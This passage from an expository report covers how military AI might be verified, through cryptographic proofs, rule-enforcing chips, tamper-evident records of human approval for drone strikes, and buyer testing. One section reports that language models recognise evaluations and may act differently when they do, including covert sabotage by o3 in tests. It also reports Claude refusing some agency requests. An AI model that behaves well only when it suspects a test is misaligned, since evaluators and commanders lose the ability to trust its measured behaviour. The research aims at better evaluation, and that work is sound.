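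Each commitment links to the previous one for the same warhead, which creates a "passport" that the state cannot rewrite. The state also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that each change follows the treaty, for example that the warhead has not gone to an undeclared site. From time to time, the other side can ask the state to open selected commitments. The software combines an American and a Russian hash, so neither government has to rely entirely on the other's standard. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

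These proofs show that the records obey the rules, but not that they are true. Perry argues that both states have strong reasons to keep their databases accurate, since errors could lead to a lost or stolen weapon and foreign intelligence might expose false records. This is a good argument about warheads already in the database, but a state could secretly build a warhead and never enter it. The proofs would not detect that warhead, just as checks on a training log do not detect undeclared chips.

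Researchers have also built zero-knowledge proofs for training and running neural networks. An operator could use one to prove that a secret model achieved a certain score on a secret set of images, if a computer could calculate the score. The method is much less useful when the answer depends on a person or an experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such checks.

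The proof by Chiesa and colleagues uses an enormous table of random ones and zeros, which stands for the outside source of answers. The prover claims to know a row containing only zeros and wants to keep its position secret. A cheat could pick any row, pretend it was all zeros, and send the same messages as an honest prover. The only way to tell them apart is to look at that row in the real table, which means learning its position. The researchers compare this to a company that claims its secret drug molecule has passed certain laboratory tests. A customer who wanted to repeat the tests would need the molecule.

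They also found a way round the problem, which is to have the outside source digitally sign each answer. Suppose a treaty required military lawyers to judge whether a targeting model chose lawful targets in classified footage. The lawyers could sign their judgements, and the operator could then prove in zero knowledge that it held valid signatures for the required number of cases. The inspectors would not see the footage, but they would have to trust the lawyers to be honest. A rival would probably not trust lawyers who worked for the inspected state, and that state might not let lawyers from anywhere else see the footage.

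### Chips that enforce the rules

An AI chip could also enforce the rules itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with a second, secure processor that monitors the chip's work. The processor could either report whether the chip had followed the agreed rules or block work that broke them. A chip that enforced the rules would keep doing so even if smugglers moved it to a secret site.

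Both sides would have to be sure that the processor had no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together, or that each could supply its own processor and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. International staff would watch the factories and take about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing. If a state had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testing would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it had slipped in just one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, and one may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

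Aarne and Petrie also suggest fitting such processors to drones, so that states could show one another that a human has to approve attacks or that the drones respect certain laws of war. They call this "quite speculative". Somebody would first have to turn the promise into a rule that a chip can check. The owner would also have to build the chip into the drone so thoroughly that mechanics could not swap it for an unrestricted one when war began. Other states would want to confirm this without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

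Aarne and Petrie also doubt that the chip could easily detect whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs. A narrower rule, such as "no launch without a signed approval", would be easier to enforce, because the chip could serve as Mittelsteadt's checkpoint without having to identify the mission.

### How well this fits military AI

Rules about large-scale computing miss small-scale AI, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge may often be enough for narrow military purposes. The secret targeting network in the example needed no more computing than 100 chips could provide in 15 days, and an armed force could put 100 chips in an ordinary office. Lowering the threshold to catch such projects would mean inspecting universities, small companies and perhaps home computers. Even a well-chosen threshold would become less useful as algorithms improved.

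States may also exempt their military sites. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In an arms control treaty, such an exemption could undo the checks on civilian sites. Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10²⁵ calculations but lets each state keep 20,000 chips in closed military buildings. At 40 per cent of peak performance, those chips could reach the limit in about two weeks. The exemption would have to cover no more than about 800 chips to ensure that they could not reach the limit within a year.

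States have accepted inspections of military sites before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes START I, which allowed short-notice inspections of suspicious activity, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. But a search for secret computing would expose more of a state's other work than a search for missiles or chemicals. A possible compromise is to let inspectors count the chips at a military site and meter their power, but not examine the data on them. This would at least limit how much training could happen there.

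A civilian model can also become a military one after inspectors have approved it. Claude, the commercial language model inside the Maven targeting system, shows how easily such models can be put to military use. Its developer could give an accurate account of the original training, and an armed force could later adapt the model with a small amount of secret data or connect it to new sources of intelligence. Secure chips could help by preventing anyone from moving the model to unapproved machines, but they would offer little protection if the armed force already had a copy or the developer's licence allowed military use.

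Inspectors can learn little about how a model behaves from the amount of computing used to train it. They might establish that a navy trained a model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations on exactly the data it declared, and still not know whether the model would mistake a fishing boat for a warship. They could at least keep the model's hash and use it to check whether any model the navy later offered for testing was the same one.

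## Proving after an attack that a human decided

Inspectors can also use hashes to preserve the evidence of a single attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a verification scheme based on this use. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They reason that a remotely controlled weapon may need only new software to become autonomous, so an inspection before an attack cannot rule out autonomous use. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because most of them have no room for a crew. But Altmann conceded in 2024 that about 40 countries already had armed drones and would not give them up soon.

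*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) proposes checking that humans control attacks, rather than that weapons have no autonomous mode. For any attack that inspectors asked about, the weapon's owner would have to show that a person had chosen the target and ordered the strike. The treaty would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, which arrive too fast for a person to decide.

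### What the station and the weapon record

The control station stores the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands that the console received and sent, and a camera view that includes the operator's hands. It also stores codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The codes might be on physical keys that the two carry, without which the weapon doesn't work. The essential part of this record runs from just before the operator selects the target until just after the order to attack. The weapon separately records its launch or shot.

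Both records stay with the owner. Only their hashes and the times go into a "glass box", a recorder with hardware and software that are open to everyone. Each station has one, and so does each weapon. The procedure has four steps:

1. When the operator orders the attack, the station's box stores the time and a hash of the station's record. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a use-of-force identifier.
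2. The weapon fires. Its box detects the shot and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data.
3. Immediately afterwards, the station sends its identifier to the weapon by radio, and the weapon's box stores that too.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, copy the contents of the boxes, and check that the boxes work and that the owner has installed them properly.

In Altmann's later version, the stations can also send their hashes to a national server, where the organisation can collect them over a secure link.

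The organisation may later ask for the original record of a particular attack. Altmann suggests waiting until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. The inspectors then recompute the hash and compare it with the one they hold to check that nobody has altered the record. The 2013 paper allowed requests only where there was evidence of illegal autonomous operation. Gubrud later considered adding a quota of random checks, and Altmann's version allows both.

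### One attack in three versions

Suppose a drone fires one missile. The table shows invented times from the two boxes in three different cases.

| Event | Normal attack | Shot before order | Broken link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station's box stores the order | 14:03:20.0 | 14:03:20.0 | 14:03:20.0 |
| Weapon's box stores the shot | 14:03:21.2 | 14:03:16.8 | 14:03:21.2 |
| Station's identifier reaches the weapon | 14:03:22.0 | 14:03:22.0 | Never |

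In the normal attack, the order came 1.2 seconds before the shot and could have caused it. The identifier in the weapon's box also shows that this drone was in contact with this station at about the time of the attack.

In the next column, the shot came 3.2 seconds before the order. If the clocks were right, the order cannot have caused it. The drone may have attacked by itself, with someone adding an approval afterwards. But an ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 1.7 seconds a day. If nobody had corrected the two clocks for a day, and one ran fast while the other ran slow, they could differ by 3.4 seconds and make a lawful attack look like a violation. Inspectors would need to know when each clock was last set. Satellite navigation signals can keep clocks accurate, but opponents often jam them.

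In the last column, the times are in the right sequence, but nothing shows that the drone received the order. Jamming may have cut the link just after the order arrived. Or the link may have failed earlier, and the drone fired by itself while the operator pressed a button that had no effect. An owner could use this ambiguity to hide autonomous attacks. Suppose it disguises 60 of them in this way, and jamming also interrupts 10 per cent of 1,940 lawful attacks. Inspectors would find 254 incomplete pairs of records, and fewer than a quarter would be violations.

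A small addition to the scheme would help in both doubtful cases. The station's box could attach a new random number to every order, and the weapon's box could include that number in the hash it computes when the weapon fires. Nobody could have known the number before the station sent the order, so its presence in the hash would show that the order arrived before the weapon fired, whatever the clocks showed.

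Even a perfect sequence of time stamps does not prove what the operator approved. If the operator selected a lorry and the missile hit a bus that drove into view a second later, the time stamps would still look normal. Inspectors would have to watch the original video to find the discrepancy.

### Choosing which records to request

Suppose the two boxes log 2,000 attacks in a year, 60 of them autonomous, and the organisation requests 100 records at random. It has slightly more than a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the 60. If only six attacks were autonomous, the chance would fall to about 27 per cent.

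Those 100 records would include three autonomous attacks on average. If a treaty excused the loss of three records in every hundred to allow for wartime damage, the owner could lose exactly the three that would incriminate it. The organisation could avoid this by excusing only losses the owner reported before learning which records the inspectors wanted.

Random selection is a poor way to find a rare violation, so the organisation also needs to act on suspicion. Altmann suggests signs that outsiders can observe without the owner's help, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm with too many independent groups for its operators to control. However, a government that asks about a particular attack reveals to the owner what its own sensors detected.

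### Forged and missing records

An attack by an unregistered weapon would not be on the list of 2,000, so no random sample from that list could find it. Inspectors could compare the number of missiles missing from a registered drone's stores with the number of shots recorded in its glass box. They could also look for strikes that outsiders documented but that match no identifier. Gubrud mentions that the records might be tied to places as well as times, which would make this matching easier. But a missing identifier would not prove a violation, because a piloted aircraft or an artillery crew could have carried out the strike.

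The owner could also record a false approval. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. A program could issue the order itself and add old footage of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and aim for evidence that is hard to forge. Software that generates video has made their camera view less convincing than it was in 2013. The glass box could make forgery harder by displaying a random number within the camera's view. Old footage would then show the wrong number, and a forger would have to produce a new scene within seconds.

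Weapons that destroy themselves are harder to verify, because a loitering munition such as the Lancet would destroy its own glass box along with the target. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. Inspectors would then have no independent record from the weapon, because the owner could invent the drone's data before hashing them. A jammed drone could not send its last data at all. Altmann treats these weapons as a variant that still needs rules, but they may account for most drone attacks in a war like Ukraine's.

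Wreckage could partly make up for this. If a drone's memory survives, investigators could recover its data with the forensic methods Kallenborn recommends and compare the data with the hash from the station. A match would also show that the captor had not forged the log, provided the drone had kept an exact copy of what it sent.

### Pressing a button and making a decision

An authentic, complete record can show that a person approved an attack, but not that the person exercised judgement. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved the shot. A glass box would have correctly confirmed that a human was in control. It would also have confirmed this for each of the 20-second reviews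 of Lavender's targets that Israeli officers described.

Gubrud and Altmann wanted a much stricter standard. The commander would need enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh the expected harm "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator would have to refuse to use a system that did not give reliable control. They also criticised the Pentagon's 2012 directive for leaving it unclear whether "selecting" a target might require moving a cursor over it or only saying "go". They suggested requiring one unmistakable action to select an ambiguous target and another to attack it. This would prevent accidental approvals, but a tired operator could still perform both actions without thinking. The ban on machine assessment would rule out any attack that depended on a targeting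 aid such as Maven, so armed forces that already use such aids would probably reject it.

Experiments support the concern that operators may simply agree with a machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to events. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students using it missed 41 per cent of the events, even though their instruments were accurate. Students without the computer missed 3 per cent.

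*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 people took part in simulated drone attacks. Participants saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label of one image and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They were not trained operators, and people who are unsure what they saw for half a second have some reason to listen to a second opinion. But the result shows that people may defer to a machine even after they have made their own choice.

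Familiarity with AI does not reliably protect people from deferring to it too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge deferred to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI may therefore make military operators defer to it more.

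An inspector looking for evidence of human judgement would need more than the 2013 record. The time spent on each target is easy to log and can reveal a pace too fast for judgement, but an operator can also wait 30 seconds without thinking. A log of what was on the screen would be more useful, especially if it showed whether the operator had opened the original video or seen only a label and a confidence score. The console could also prompt the operator to enter their own view before it displayed the machine's advice, so that the record showed how often the advice changed the decision.

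The rejection rate means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose it is wrong about 10 per cent of targets, and a careful operator catches half of these errors. That operator should reject about five of every hundred suggestions, and would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of approving all hundred. A hundred approvals in a row would suggest that nobody was checking. If the software is wrong only once in a thousand times, even a careful operator would probably approve all hundred.

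Airports handle a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine and recording how many they notice. An armed force could do this with false targets in exercises. In combat, it would need a completely reliable way to withdraw them before anyone fired. The results would be better evidence of judgement than any measure of the time operators spend on a decision, but a rival who saw them would also learn which of the software's mistakes the operators tend to miss.

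The audits might also improve operators' behaviour. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Operators might likewise make fewer errors if they know that an outsider could review any of their attacks.

For planned strikes, however, even a full record of the operator's last minutes before launch may begin too late. In Minab, the known error was in a database entry that was already years old when the missile was launched. A record of that launch would have shown people following the procedure correctly with the wrong coordinates. The sealed record would also have to include the target file and the names of the people who checked it.

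### Would armed forces accept it?

Altmann argues that the technology isn't a major obstacle. Armed forces already record their remote attacks routinely, and hash programs are widely used, so they would only have to add the glass boxes and a way of reading them. He considers the cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is reasonable for a large, multimillion-dollar drone. But a 50-dollar tamper-resistant box would add a tenth to the price of a disposable 500-dollar drone, as well as making it heavier.

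In return, owners could refute false allegations, and by proving their own compliance they would encourage others to comply. Gubrud thinks the prospect of exposure would be enough to deter violations. He and Altmann add that a militarily important autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which a state could hardly hide. That argument is weaker for software that engineers can test in simulations, or on drones that appear to be flying under remote control.

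Military secrecy is a more serious obstacle than cost. Waiting a year to release the record protects troop positions, but the video would still reveal the camera's range and night performance, and the drone may stay in service for decades. Gubrud and Altmann answer that the owner could reveal only selected details. A single hash of the whole record does not allow this, because removing even one frame changes the hash. The box would have to hash the command log, the view of the hands and each second of video separately. Short entries would also need added random data, as in Perry's warhead database, or a rival could guess their contents. The owner could then release the command log and withhold the video, but inspectors who saw only the log could not judge whether the commander knew enough to attack.

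The organisation's database is also more sensitive than Gubrud and Altmann suggest when they write that a leak would reveal "only strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but each identifier includes a time, so a rival who stole the database could see how many attacks each station had ordered and when. More frequent uploads would make this information more current.

An owner may also refuse to hand over a record that proves it complied. Video of an officer knowingly ordering an unlawful attack would show that a human was in control, but it would also be evidence of a war crime. Inspectors could not tell from the refusal whether the owner was hiding a war crime or a lack of human control.

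Both sides would also have to trust the glass boxes. Inspectors would fear that the owner had tampered with the boxes, and the owner would fear that they transmitted its drones' positions. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls the authentication of inspection equipment an open problem in arms control. Under New START, inspectors mainly checked that their neutron detectors responded to a known source, and did little or nothing to check the counter's software for tampering. An equivalent check on a glass box would confirm that it recorded a test shot, but not that it would record every real one.

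There appears to be no published test of the scheme since 2013. In 2024, Altmann still listed its development and testing as work to be done, along with a systematic study of how states might cheat. He suggests starting with simulations and then moving on to trials with governments. One of his models is the UK-Norway Initiative, in which British and Norwegian teams practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead. Altmann says the method can achieve an "adequate degree of certainty", but this remains a prediction until someone runs such trials.

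Diplomats have not agreed on the rule the scheme is supposed to check. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" and provide understandable displays. It also mentions limiting the number of attacks that a weapon "can undertake autonomously", which implies that some such attacks are permissible. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text's references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that even the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a binding treaty, would prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Under a rule that permits some autonomous attacks, inspectors would have to establish what the weapon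 attacked and within what limits, as well as whether a person gave the order. Glass boxes could preserve that evidence too, but the parties would have to decide in advance what to record.

A state could deposit hashes of its records without a treaty. Altmann proposes that governments do this with a trusted intermediary as a confidence-building measure. If a rival later claimed that a drone had chosen its own target, the government could release the record, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it since the government deposited the hash.

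## Testing a system with limited access to data and code

A buyer or an ally has to decide whether to rely on a system before it is used, often based on a demonstration and the supplier's word. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes this problem in Africa, where governments depend on suppliers' claims about how a weapon identifies targets, when it holds fire and whether its safeguards remain active. Existing controls on arms transfers do not require anyone to check these functions independently. The paper cites a 2025 study that found 167 drone systems with autonomous features among the purchases of the African Union and 19 African countries between 2000 and 2024. Some of these systems may not use AI, so the figure is not a definitive count of AI weapons.

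### Before the first trial

Suppose a government in the Sahel wants to buy a drone whose software identifies pickup trucks with mounted guns. It should first write down the conditions in which it will use the drone, including the altitude, the dusty months, the hours of low sun, the markets where ordinary pickups are common, and the camouflage its opponents use. It should also define failure separately for missing an armed truck and for marking a farmer's truck as armed. The supplier can reduce either error while increasing the other by changing the software's confidence threshold for reporting a target, so a low rate of one error doesn't show that the software works well.

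The buyer then asks for documents. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, lists testing records, change logs and audit rights, as well as the questions of who controls remote updates and what the supplier's home government could require the supplier to do. Test records help the buyer decide what to test, though they do not prove that the drone works. If they include no flights in dust, for example, the buyer should test the drone in dust first.

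The contract has to secure these rights because the buyer loses most of its leverage after paying. The Future Society proposes that African states agree on common terms that require suppliers to declare autonomous functions and targeting limits, give access to test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. Buyers would verify the system at delivery and after updates, and could suspend or end the contract if the system did not match the supplier's claims. States could share the cost by using regional assessors, as the African Commission on Nuclear Energy already pools verification in its field.

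Suppliers may refuse to share their data and code. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) observe that companies often keep their methods secret for fear of losing a competitive advantage. They suggest that products could stay closed to the general market while "trusted government partners" audit them under strict contracts. This could work between NATO members, but a government that the supplier's home state does not consider a trusted partner would still have to rely on its own tests.

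### Tests the supplier has not seen

A supplier who knows the test images can train the software on them or keep adjusting it until the score improves. The buyer should therefore film its own trucks and keep the footage away from the supplier. If the software runs only on the supplier's server, the supplier can see every image the buyer submits, so the buyer can use each image as a secret test only once.

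Even a few test conditions can produce too many combinations to test. Five conditions, such as dust, light, altitude, background and type of truck, with four settings each, give 1,024 combinations. But a well-chosen set of 16 includes every pairing of settings from any two conditions. A buyer who tested those 16 repeatedly could find a fault that appears when dust coincides with low sun, but might miss one that also requires a particular type of truck.

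The buyer should also test changes that seem unimportant. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an AI system's performance can drop sharply because of variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant, perhaps a new tarpaulin or a different video format. A system that works when visibility is two kilometres and when it is six may not work at four. Lindelauf and Meerveld criticise a similar assumption in some mission-planning software, that small changes in a situation produce small changes in the outcome.

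Next, the buyer should hire a team to deceive the drone. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked out in unofficial talks. They include testing in realistic conditions and testing specifically against deliberate attacks on the model and its data. The agreement between experts from rival countries is encouraging, though their governments have not committed to any of these practices.

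The results of these attacks have to be interpreted differently from those of ordinary trials. Suppose a paint pattern hides a truck from the software 90 per cent of the time. Random trials would never include the pattern, so the drone could pass 30,000 of them. An opponent who discovered the pattern and painted it on half its trucks would hide 45 per cent of its fleet. If the team fails to find such a pattern in two weeks, the buyer learns only that this team could not find one in that time. The report should therefore state how long the team worked, what access it had and which methods it tried.

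The experts also recommend testing the whole system, including its operators. Operators may catch the software's mistakes or, like the participants in the simulated drone attacks, accept them. The error rate in use may therefore differ from the software's own error rate.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the drone completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9 per cent. The buyer can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. For a failure rate p and n trials, the chance of no failures is

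(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one trial every ten minutes, day and night, the trials would take almost seven months.

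The table gives the approximate number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence if the buyer fixes the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance.

| Failures permitted | Below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

These figures mean that a drone with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass no more than about one time in 20, not that a drone that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If the supplier can retake the test as often as it likes, even a bad drone will eventually pass by luck. A good drone may also fail. With a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, within the 1 per cent limit, a drone has only about a 41 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Permitting one failure in 470 trials raises that drone's chance of passing to about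 59 per cent, with the same protection for the buyer.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the buyer flies the drone ten times at each of 30 sites, and the drone either always succeeds or always fails at any one site. The 300 flights then provide only as much information as 30, so they support a limit of about 9.5 per cent.

Testers can run many simulated trials cheaply, but 30,000 simulated successes support a claim about real flights only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures. The buyer needs some real flights to check this. The experts in the CNAS summary therefore want test plans to state how testers will validate their simulations.

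### When the mission differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. Suppose the drone has passed 300 trials in clear weather, but 5 per cent of its real missions take place in dust, which was absent from the tests, and 40 per cent of those dusty missions fail. They add 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If the drone fails 1 per cent of its other missions, the total is 2.95 per cent, nearly three times the limit that the trials appeared to establish.

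More trials in clear weather would hardly help. Even if they led to improvements that cut the clear-weather failure rate to one in 10,000, the total would still be 2.01 per cent. If the buyer instead tests in the milder dust storms, which account for three of the five percentage points, and the supplier fixes faults until the drone fails only 1 per cent of the time, as in clear weather, the total falls to 1.78 per cent. This would probably take far fewer trials.

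The buyer does not know the 40 per cent figure in advance, and may not know the 5 per cent figure either. It can estimate the 5 per cent figure from its own records of weather and past missions, which the supplier usually does not have. These records are less useful in war, because the opponent will try to fight in the conditions where the drone performs worst.

Each update requires new trials, so if the supplier retrains the software every month, the buyer needs about 300 new failure-free trials a month to keep supporting the 1 per cent limit. The overall score can stay the same even when the system fails on different cases. The old and new versions might each fail 20 of the same 1,000 cases but have only five of those failures in common, which means the new version fails 15 cases that the old one passed. The buyer should compare the two versions case by case and add new cases that the supplier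 has not seen. The buyer also needs to control when updates reach the drone, or it may learn of one only after a mission has gone wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

A system can pass a test because its software recognizes the test and behaves differently. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and fully apply the pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A weapons supplier could do something similar with a simple program that looked for a known test range on a drone's map.

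Large language models, which produce text and increasingly serve as planning and intelligence aids, may recognise a test without being programmed to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

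A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that it can. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task, and its rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But models were less likely to act covertly when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

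In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had found no egregious misconduct in preliminary tests. However, the model had often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's tendencies without substantial further experiments.

Suppose a planning aid gives reckless advice in 5 per cent of the cases it classifies as real, but never in those it classifies as tests. It correctly identifies 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real situations for tests. Testers would see reckless advice in 1 per cent of cases, while commanders would receive it in 4 per cent. Running more of the same tests would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but would not correct it.

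The best way to keep a system from recognizing tests is to make them indistinguishable from ordinary work, for example by using real requests with the sensitive details changed. Outsiders rarely have such requests, but the armed force using the system does, and it can also mix test cases into the system's routine work, as airports do to test their X-ray screeners.

### What each level of access leaves out

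The table starts with the least access. Each row assumes that the tester also has the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What it adds | What the tester still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on the supplier's server | Error rates on the tester's own cases | Secret tests, and proof that the weapon runs the same version |
| A sealed copy on the tester's computers | Secret tests and a hash to compare with the weapon's software | A way to tell a confident answer from a guess |
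| Confidence scores and logs | Signs of whether the software is unsure when it is wrong | The internal causes of an error |
| The network's numbers | A faster search for deceptions, and a view of internal activity | Knowledge of what the network learned from |
| Training data and development records | Gaps in the training, and test cases that leaked into it | Performance in combat |
| Combat records | Failures in real use | The opponent's next countermeasure |

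An ordinary buyer probably gains most from the sealed copy, because it allows secret tests and asks relatively little of the supplier. Access to the network's numbers helps more with finding deceptions. A team that has the numbers can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and change the ones that matter most, while a team limited to queries has to change an image, see whether the answer changes and try again.

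Even allowing queries can be risky for the owner. A tester needs tens of thousands of them to support a claim that the failure rate is very low, and that many may also be enough to find camouflage that fools the network or to train an imitation of it on its answers. An owner might accept this risk with an ally, but probably not with a rival. The owner could instead run the rival's tests in a guarded room and release only the total score, but then the rival would not learn which conditions caused the failures.

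Access to the network's numbers also allows testers to use interpretability methods, which can show, for instance, which parts of an image most affected an answer. If they show that the software identifies armed trucks by the road beneath them, testers know to try the same trucks on sand. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, a result that ordinary queries would not have produced.

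Interpretability is most useful for finding faults and suggesting further tests. Researchers who find no dangerous pattern may have looked for the wrong one. Lindelauf and Meerveld add that even in object detection, explanations are sensitive to the type of model, its training data and where it operates, and that they often become less reliable when the data change. The method is therefore likely to be weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where a buyer most needs an explanation.

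### Developers who cannot see how their models are used

A developer has the model and the training data but may know very little about what an armed force does with them. Court documents from the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, describe this in unusual detail. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply chain risk.

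Under Secretary Emil Michael justified this in a memorandum that described the model as "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared it might conceal biases, or backdoors that would let someone interfere with it. He also wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down the deployed copy of a model it has delivered.

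Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but the company does not receive these scores. Its bans are enforced only by contract, so if an officer used Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, Anthropic could not technically prevent it and would have no direct way to find out. These facts come largely from Anthropic's own declarations, but the declarations are fairly strong evidence because the government had strong reason to contest them and offered no rebuttal.

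Anthropic believed from its training and testing of Claude that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but it could not observe the conditions in which the department used it. The department knew those conditions but had not trained the model. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the model's answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these tests.

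The judge noted that the government had not explained in the record why such tests would fail to detect hidden biases. One possible reason is that 300 random tests have about a 97 per cent chance of missing a flaw that affects one prompt in 10,000. But this is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box AI.

Michael also feared "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The court found that deployed models are static and that Anthropic must train a new model to replace an old one. An approved copy therefore cannot change unnoticed, but it can still perform worse when the war around it changes, a problem known as distribution shift.

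A developer can still shape the next version before delivering it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding the department's fear of such manipulation reasonable. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

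An earlier incident shows why a buyer has to test the exact version it will use. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial model rather than the government one, so tests of the government model alone would not have revealed the refusals. Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence.

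### Can any method rule out catastrophic escalation?

Fujimoto and Benz claim that no current method can verify whether an advanced model used in military applications will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They make this claim in a single sentence, after describing simulated crises in which language models escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons. They do not examine the possible methods individually.

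If verification means establishing beforehand that a model will never make a reckless recommendation in a crisis, testing cannot achieve it, and better tests alone would not change this. Even 30,000 simulated crises without such a recommendation would support only the claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, and only if the simulations resembled real crises and the model did not treat them as tests. There have been too few real nuclear crises to check either condition.

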